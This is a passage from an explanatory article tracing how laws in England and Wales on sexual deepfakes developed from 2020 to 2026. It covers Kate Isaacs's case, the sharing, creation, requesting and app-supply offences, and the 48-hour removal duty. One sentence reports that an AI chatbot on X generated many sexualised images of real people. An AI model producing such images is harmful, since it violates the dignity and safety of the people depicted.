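She told the BBC that the Bill's contents were already out of date. When work on it began three years earlier, people thought of making deepfakes as a job for trained specialists, but by 2022 anyone could make one with an app. She objected in Metro that if a review took five years, its findings would be obsolete before anyone acted on them. She also told inews that lawmaking was too slow. The inews interview probably came out slightly before the others, since the Christian charity CARE quoted it in *Deepfake pornography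 is ruining women's lives*, dated September 2022.

She also wanted the government to regulate porn sites and social media companies. She stressed to inews that she meant businesses that operate openly in Britain, not the dark web, and that they should be held accountable for what they do there. #NotYourPorn had been calling for such regulation since before the attack.

Isaacs's demand of app makers was newer. She told the BBC that any app should be able to detect sexual content, and that companies that had not spent money and time on preventing abuse were "culpable".

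In late November 2022 the government promised to make sharing sexual deepfakes a crime. Isaacs called such changes "huge wins", but she told Dawson (2022), in *Will the Online Safety Bill really stop deepfake porn?*, that image-based sexual abuse needed separate laws, a dedicated team and a review almost every year. Parliament rarely revises criminal law that often, but it has come fairly close on this subject, with new Acts in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

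### What #NotYourPorn asked for, before and after

Only the campaign's demands from 2019 and 2020 clearly predate the attack, and they were all about real footage. The next useful document is Centenary Action Group's *The Online Safety Bill and Online Harms Against Women* (September 2021), a joint briefing that #NotYourPorn and many other organisations signed. It came out about nine months after the likely date of the attack and a year before Isaacs spoke publicly about it.

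The briefing mentions creating and sharing deepfake pornography twice, both times at the end of a list of online harms, and makes no separate recommendation about it. For intimate images in general, it recommends a sexual offence with no test of motive, automatic anonymity for people who report the crime, and legal aid. It also supports a regulator that could order sites to remove images.

In June 2024, shortly before a general election, #NotYourPorn published a set of demands with Glamour, the End Violence Against Women Coalition and Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University. This time they included a separate demand on sexual deepfakes, asking the next government to criminalise making one without consent or asking someone else to make one. Much of the rest developed ideas from 2021, including a law based on consent, court orders to remove images, and an Online Abuse Commission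 to hold technology companies to account.

Deepfakes did become more prominent in the campaign's demands, but the attack on Isaacs was probably not the main reason. If it had changed the campaign's priorities at once, the 2021 briefing might have shown this, although many groups had to agree on that text, so it is a poor guide to any one group's priorities. By 2024 the tools were also much easier to use, and sharing a sexual deepfake was already a crime, so the obvious gap in the law was making one. Even in 2024 there was no separate demand about app makers. The nearest was that technology companies should design their products to be safe.

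### From intent to consent

In 2022 the BBC explained that sharing intimate images without consent was a crime in Scotland, but that elsewhere in the UK prosecutors had to prove an intention to cause distress. The offence in England and Wales, which Parliament created in the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015, also excluded images that were sexual only because someone had altered them. It therefore did not cover the face swap of Isaacs, however obvious the intention to hurt her.

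The Law Commission published its final report on intimate image abuse on 7 July 2022 (Allen, *Deepfake Porn and the Law Commission's Final Report on Intimate Image Abuse*). The Commission recommended a consent-based sharing offence, which would make it a crime to share an intimate image, real or fake, without the consent of the person shown, whatever the motive. It did not recommend a creation offence, which would make it a crime to produce a fake intimate image even if nobody else saw it.

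The case against intent-based wording is partly practical. According to the Centenary Action Group's briefing, people who commit this kind of abuse often have several motives, these motives change over time, and most crimes require no proof of motive. The deepfake maker Gorkem, for example, worked for money and his own gratification, and could have denied wanting to distress anyone. But a purely consent-based offence can catch people who meant no harm, such as a teenager who passes on a picture as a joke. The Law Commission's answer was to let motive affect the maximum sentence but not the basic test of guilt.

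Parliament largely followed this plan in the Online Safety Act 2023. *Non-consensual intimate images*, a guide by the law firm JMW, traces the sharing offence to section 188 of that Act, which took effect on 31 January 2024. Sharing an image without consent carries up to six months in prison, or up to two years if the person meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for sexual gratification. Threatening to share an image also carries up to two years. In January 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd, confirmed to the House of Lords that the law covers deepfakes and pictures of people in their underwear, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026).

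### Making a fake, or asking for one

The Conservative government proposed making it an offence to create sexual deepfakes in April 2024, but its bill fell when the election was called. The Labour government put forward its own version in January 2025 as an amendment to a data bill. McGlynn (2025), in *Victory for Consent-Based Deepfake Abuse Law*, writes that ministers at first wanted the offence to require proof of specific motives. She credits their change of mind to campaigners and to a House of Lords debate led by Charlotte Owen, a Conservative peer.

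The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* makes it an offence to intentionally create a fake intimate image of an adult who does not consent, without reasonably believing that they do, whatever the creator's motive. The Act still allows for harmless conduct through a defence of "reasonable excuse", which the accused must prove and the government must review within two years.

The Act also makes it an offence to ask someone else to make such an image. This applies even if nobody makes the image, and wherever in the world the other person is. Accepting an offer can count as asking. Isaacs had complained to Metro that Dina's colleague had a "perfectly legal" way to commission fakes of her, but this is no longer legal in England and Wales.

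Both offences carry up to six months in prison, a fine or both. Prosecutors must bring a case within three years of the offence and within six months of having enough evidence. Courts can also deprive an offender of a phone or laptop that holds the image, according to the explanatory note to *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*.

The Act passed in June 2025, but the offences did not come into force immediately. Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2025) records that in July a minister said only that they would do so "in due course". The government acted in January 2026, after an AI chatbot on X, formerly Twitter, had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Westminster Brief's *Social Media* quotes a minister promising the Commons that the offence would be in force that week. A minister signed the regulations that week, on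 15 January, but the offences did not take effect until 6 February.

That was more than five years after the attack on Isaacs, which seems to support her complaint about slowness. Once ministers had decided to act, the last step took less than four weeks.

### Removal within 48 hours

The rule on removal came from a different bill. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Owen told the Lords in March 2026 that the survivors who inspired her amendment included Christina Trevanion, a television presenter who had struggled to get sexual deepfakes of herself taken offline. The government wrote its own version, which became section 100 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* and took effect on 29 June 2026.

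A site that hosts users' posts must now have systems designed to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report from the person shown or someone acting for them. The systems must also cover any copies the company identifies, and search engines have a matching duty. A company may refuse if it considers that the image is not covered or that the person reporting it has no standing. According to JMW's summary of the announcement, the government threatened companies with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or a block on their services in the UK.

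Had this rule existed in 2020, Isaacs's colleague could have used it to report the video on her behalf, but it would not have covered the threats or the addresses. The rule also depends on Ofcom, which planned to consult on the new duty only by the end of 2026, as Global Dating Insights' *Ofcom Strengthens Rules on Non-Consensual Intimate Images* (2026) reports.

Ofcom is meanwhile using older duties under the 2023 Act against porn sites. Its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) describes contact with 25 high-risk services and investigations into the providers of two adult services. The programme's main tool is hash matching, the kind of fingerprinting that Isaacs criticised in 2020. She objected that victims lacked the original footage, which is less of a problem with a deepfake because the file to register is the fake itself. But someone has to find the fake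 first, and hash matching cannot recognise a new one.

### A law for the app makers

The same 2026 Act comes closest to meeting Isaacs's demand about apps. Under Section 99, making or supplying software for generating fake intimate images is a crime with a maximum sentence of three years. A developer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to stop people using the product to make such images of others without their consent. Isaacs proposed much the same standard to the BBC when she blamed companies that had put no resources into prevention.

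How far the law reaches is less certain. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the developer made or supplied the product for that use. An app that advertises fake nudes should easily meet it, but an ordinary face-swapping app that some customers misuse is a harder case. Nothing suggests that ministers took the idea from Isaacs.

### The attack under three versions of the law

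The table shows how the changes to the law in England and Wales apply to what Isaacs described. It includes asking someone to make the video, since it may have been commissioned.

| What someone did | In 2020 | From 31 January 2024 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the video | No offence | No offence | Creation offence, up to six months |
| Asked for the video, if anyone did | No offence | No offence | Requesting offence, up to six months |
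| Posted it | Outside the 2015 offence, but possibly a crime under general laws on offensive messages or harassment | Sharing offence, up to six months, or two years with a motive such as causing distress | Sharing offence, with the same penalties |
| Threatened her with rape | A crime under general laws on threatening messages | A specific offence of sending threatening communications, up to five years | The same offence |
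| Published her addresses | No offence of its own, but possibly part of harassment | No change | No change |

The threats were therefore criminal from the start, and the person who posted the video may also have broken the law. Harassment is harder to establish because it normally requires the same person to act at least twice. Strangers who each post one comment can together frighten someone as badly as a persistent stalker without any of them meeting that requirement. The new laws have done least about the doxing.

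None of the new offences applies to what people did in 2020. The maker of the video committed no creation offence because none existed then. Anyone who reposts the video today without Isaacs's consent commits the sharing offence, however old the file is, and she could report the new post under the 48-hour rule.

Prosecutors also need a suspect, and Isaacs never learned who made the video. Chris Evans, a barrister, told Dawson that police would probably prosecute mostly known perpetrators whose devices they could seize, because they lack the resources to pursue anonymous users. The case of another deepfake survivor, who uses the pseudonym Jodie, fits that prediction. She knew the man responsible, and PoliticsHome reports that the Metropolitan Police secured a conviction in a case with 14 victims, despite legal advice that the offence would be exceptionally difficult to prove. Gorkem told the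 BBC that he would stop if he could be traced, so the risk of being identified may deter someone like him more than the length of the sentence.

### What campaigners still want

On the day the creation offence took effect, campaigners delivered a petition with 73,000 signatures to Downing Street calling for further action. The End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Survivors and campaigners welcome new deepfake law* (2026) objects that the 2025 Act does not ensure the removal of images, hold technology companies meaningfully to account or offer victims an easy route to redress outside the criminal courts. The coalition also considers the definition of "intimate" too narrow, because it may not cover a plain bikini picture, or a picture of a woman without the hijab she normally wears, even though such a picture can put her in danger.

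The 48-hour rule and the offence for app makers have since met some of these demands. However, the rule requires companies to run a system, whereas the campaigners want victims to be able to get a takedown order from a civil court, which would legally require a site or platform to remove a particular image. This matters in a case like Isaacs's because a court can make an order against a site without knowing who posted the image.

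The 2026 Act also provides for image deletion orders, which make offenders destroy their copies. These orders require a conviction, and as of August 2026 they had no start date. There is also no commission yet to take up individual complaints. Ofcom supervises companies' systems and does not handle individual cases, so victims still have few options if a site ignores their report.

### Who gets the credit

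Some press coverage partly credits Isaacs for the sharing offence. Dawson attributes the government's November 2022 promise to the spread of deepfakes, the Law Commission's recommendations and "the tireless work of activists like Isaacs". A 2023 newspaper feature, *The real life women whose faces have been stolen by AI*, says the promise came "largely thanks to Kate and women like her".

The order of events does not support "largely". The Law Commission had recommended the offence three months before the BBC published Isaacs's story. The government's announcement also covered hidden cameras and "downblousing" (secretly photographing down a woman's top), which were unrelated to her case. The announcement came about five weeks after the BBC's report, so the publicity may have made a promise more attractive to ministers, but Dawson names no minister or amendment that Isaacs's testimony influenced.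 Isaacs probably helped build public support for a change that lawyers had already designed.

There is less reason to credit Isaacs with the creation offence. The Guardian's December 2025 account of the campaign for it names Owen, McGlynn, Jodie, and Elena Michael and Iman Mazhari of #NotYourPorn, but not Isaacs. Michael, whom the End Violence Against Women Coalition describes as #NotYourPorn's co-founder and director, said in February 2026 that the law "has been crafted from Jodie's experience". Durham University's *Reforming criminal laws on deepfakes and image-based sexual abuse* treats McGlynn's research as central. A university and a campaign have reasons to promote their own people, but these accounts agree on most of the names, and Isaacs's is not among them.

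Her clearest contribution to the later laws is indirect. She founded #NotYourPorn, which was part of the coalition that won the creation offence, though by then other people were speaking for the campaign.
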